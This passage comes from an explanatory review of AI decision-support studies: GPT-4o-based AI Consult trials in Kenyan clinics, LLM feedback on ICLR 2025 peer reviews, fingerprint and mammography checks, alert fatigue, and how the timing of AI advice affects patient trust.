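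The drop in red alerts at the first check suggests that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts. Their notes became longer, and the doctors on the panel judged those notes without seeing the visits. Patients also spent longer with the clinician, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

The panel found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, and in 21 percent where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68 and 34 percent. The alerts therefore did indicate a higher risk of error, but many errors got past both the clinician and the software.

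OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded this study and helped analyse it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and counted treatment failures within 14 days. These included unplanned emergency care, return visits for unresolved symptoms, and harm from a missed diagnosis.

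Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of AI Consult patients but only 9 percent of control patients. Neither result shows a clear effect, but the researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a modest benefit remains possible.

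The comparison may also understate what AI Consult can do. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the software and learned from it. This time, clinicians also had no extra incentives to follow the alerts. As in the earlier study, the clinicians with AI Consult kept better records, and expert reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

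Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate in about 4 percent. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716. Partial compliance probably explains most of these. A clinician might, for example, order the test that an alert recommends but keep the antibiotic that it advises against. A system that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would miss such cases.

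### Peer review

Software can also check scientists' reviews of conference papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. They selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. An hour after a review was submitted, the system posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see. The comments, which reviewers were free to ignore, prompted them to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might answer their questions, and suggested politer wording.

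Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers revised 26.6 percent, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The groups aren't quite alike, because the system gave no feedback on reviews selected for it that were already well written. If all of those selected reviews without feedback count as unrevised, the rate is still 22 percent. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these 100 from reviewers who used most of their feedback, so the figure doesn't describe a typical revision.

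The feedback had little effect on scores or acceptance decisions. Before the authors replied, 8.1 percent of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5 percent of those who did not, and average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

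This is to be expected, because the system was never given the scores and its feedback didn't dispute them. A reviewer who had written that the experiments were unconvincing could add which experiments were missing and still recommend rejection. As in the older critiquing systems, the feedback criticized the reasoning, and reviewers could accept it without admitting that their conclusion was wrong. Even so, about three quarters left their reviews unchanged. Those who had submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, perhaps because they had more time or were more conscientious.

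### Fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a print left at a crime scene came from a particular person. The print is often smudged, and an examiner who has seen the suspect's print may start to find the same details in the smudge. This happened after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, when the FBI wrongly linked a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner marked seven points on the print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the error was one reason the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on analysing the crime-scene print first.

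Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner records an analysis of the crime-scene print, and how confident they are in it, before they see the suspect's print. An earlier version of the procedure allowed any later change as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They don't want to forbid changes altogether, because the suspect's print can also reveal a genuine oversight. Instead, they suggest several possible limits:

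- Cap the number of changes, or the share of the analysis that the examiner can change.
- Let the examiner add details but not delete any.
- Let the examiner revise details recorded with low confidence, but have a second examiner check any change to a high-confidence detail without knowing the background, or prohibit such changes.

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) shows how often such rules would apply. In the experiment, 170 examiners each compared 22 pairs of prints, using software that displayed the second print only after they had finished marking the first. Examiners then added or deleted details on the first print in 90.3 percent of the comparisons where they declared a match, and every examiner made at least one change.

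These examiners changed their first answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, probably because the examiners had recorded evidence rather than a verdict. Adding a detail doesn't contradict the first analysis the way changing "normal" to "cancer" does, and it may support the conclusion the examiner is starting to reach. Recording a first answer therefore doesn't always anchor people to it.

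Many of the changes led to correct conclusions. Examiners had judged some prints good enough to rule a person out but too poor to identify anyone. They later declared a match for 26 percent of these prints when the second print came from the same finger, so a ban on changes would have prevented some correct matches. The examiners made one false match, and they had added almost all of its matching details after seeing the second print. A rule that allows additions but not deletions wouldn't have stopped this error, but a cap on changes might have.

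The expanded version of the procedure applies the same reasoning to other information that could influence examiners. They start with the most objective and relevant information and leave the most biasing until last. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, provides a worksheet for this in *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025).

Machine output can also bias a person's judgment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches from a face-recognition program. The researchers assigned the program's similarity scores at random, but participants still thought that the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74 percent of participants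 picked one of them. A police force could hide the scores until an officer has compared the faces, but the researchers didn't test whether that would help.

### Whether the timing made the difference

The Kenyan and ICLR studies randomly assigned people or reviews to a complete system or to no system, so they are good evidence that the system changed what people wrote. But none of the studies described here shows that deciding first works better than seeing the same advice earlier. To test that, Penda would have had to show some clinicians GPT-4o's suggestions before they entered a diagnosis, and ICLR would have had to give some reviewers feedback while they were still writing.

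PRAIM also compared a complete system with ordinary practice, but without random assignment. The count of 204 cancers shows that some radiologists changed a finished decision after a warning and that this often mattered. Eisemann and colleagues write that showing the warning late limits automation bias. They may be right, but no radiologist in the study saw the suspicious areas marked from the start, so we can't tell how many of the 204 cancers radiologists would have found that way, or how many healthy women they would have recalled.

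The fingerprint experiment used the same order for everyone. Ulery and colleagues cite earlier work in which examiners generally marked more details when they saw the first print beside a matching one than when they saw it alone. This supports the idea that the second print influences what examiners see, though most of the effect came from a subset of the prints. The earlier work doesn't show that requiring a first analysis reduces false matches.

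Penda's change to the trigger is the closest to a test of timing in real work. But it only compared a late check with a slightly earlier one, and many other parts of the software changed during the same period.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. Designers can reduce it by setting a high threshold for showing a warning. PRAIM's software used a separate model for the safety net, tuned to avoid false alarms, and radiologists saw a warning in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations. By contrast, Penda's clinicians got a red alert at the first check in more than a third of visits.

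To limit the number of alerts, Penda's staff gave the model examples of what should trigger a red alert, such as missing vital signs, and loosened the requirement for a complete medical history. They also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics didn't have. An early version had a fault: acknowledging one alert triggered a new check of the half-written note, which could set off another alert, and so on.

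The designers also learned that clinicians who saw no message waited in case a warning was still on its way. The first version showed nothing when the software found no fault, so Penda added the green tick. A disagreement-only display has the same weakness if the software takes more than a moment to respond, because a blank screen could mean either that the software has found no fault or that it hasn't finished.

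Checking after the decision can also make software look less accurate than it is. Suppose a program flags 15 of 1,000 mammograms, and 5 of those 15 show cancer. The radiologist has already found 4 of the 5 cancers and called 3 of the 10 harmless cases suspicious, so she sees warnings only for the other 8, one of which is a cancer. To her, the program seems wrong seven times out of eight, although one in three of its flags was right. In a concurrent design, she would also have seen the flags that matched her own findings, and might have trusted the program more.

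It is hard to say how much of the resistance in these studies came from fatigue. An unresolved red alert at Penda could mean that the clinician never saw it, clicked it away unread, or read it and disagreed. Designers also can't assume that people will accept a warning just because they seldom see one. Radiologists in PRAIM saw warnings very rarely and rejected more than half of them. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial saw them much more often and followed at least part of the advice in 77 percent of them, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

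### The record of an overruled warning

A system that makes people respond to warnings records every refusal, which can help explain what went wrong. During the first Kenyan study, staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI Consult group. In three of these, the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died after several red alerts recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early on, when red alerts didn't always appear and the software wasn't yet recording acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

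The record can also be unfair to the person who overruled the warning. Only about 9 percent of PRAIM's warnings led to a cancer diagnosis during the study, and even among the warnings that radiologists accepted, 81 percent did not. But if a woman develops breast cancer two years after a radiologist rejected a warning about her mammogram, the rejection will look like negligence. The outcome alone doesn't show that the radiologist was careless, so a fair reviewer would have to look at the image and consider how often similar warnings are false.

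Fear of such a review could push people to accept warnings they believe are wrong. Penda's practice of ranking clinicians by their unresolved red alerts creates a similar pressure. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medication down. In such a case, the easiest way for clinicians to improve their ranking is to accept the alert or reword the note. The freelancers described earlier had the opposite incentive and accepted less advice when an evaluator could count their switches. An employer that wants good judgment would have to check a sample of both accepted and rejected warnings, as the experts in the Kenyan trial did.

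Deciding before seeing AI advice may offer some protection against blame. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, describe an earlier experiment in which laypeople judged a fictional malpractice case. The doctor had disagreed with AI advice that turned out to be right. Participants judged the doctor less harshly if the doctor had read the scan once without the AI and again with it than if the doctor had read it only once, after seeing the advice.

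### What patients think of the order

Schaffernak and colleagues ran two experiments on how a doctor's use of AI affects patients' trust. The participants, 489 in the first experiment and 570 in the second, were members of the public in Germany who imagined being the patient in four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in an image of the retina, which the researchers call "descriptive" support, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together or assessed the images first.

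| Doctor's use of AI (second experiment) | Trust in the decision (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlights, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlights, seen after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

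Participants trusted the decision least when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis together with the images. When the doctor judged the images first, trust was about half a point higher and no longer significantly lower than when the AI only highlighted features. With highlights, the order made no difference to trust. Ratings of how trustworthy the doctor seemed followed the same pattern. The order had a smaller effect on participants' willingness to follow the advice, and that effect could be due to chance.

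This study did vary the timing of the AI support while keeping its type the same. But the participants were mostly part-time students in their twenties, and their own eyesight was not at risk. They also didn't learn whether the doctor and the AI had agreed, which would probably matter to a real patient. In the comments, many said they feared that a wrong suggestion would influence the doctor, and they wanted the AI to give a second opinion after the doctor had formed a view.

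Patients may therefore expect more protection from this order than it provides. In the dermatology experiment, deciding first made no clear difference to the physicians' final accuracy, and radiologists can still accept a false warning after their own reading. The experiment with patients measured how they see the process, so it gives a clinic a reason to tell them that the doctor decides first, but no evidence that the diagnosis will be better.

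A doctor who tells the patient a diagnosis before checking it may gain the patient's trust but also become less willing to correct a mistake. In the versions where the doctor judged first, the doctor told the patient their assessment before looking at the AI's output, and some participants said they found this reassuring. But Penda's clinicians found it uncomfortable to go back on a plan they had already explained to a patient. A doctor could avoid this by telling the patient only that they have recorded a first assessment, and sharing the diagnosis after seeing the AI's output.
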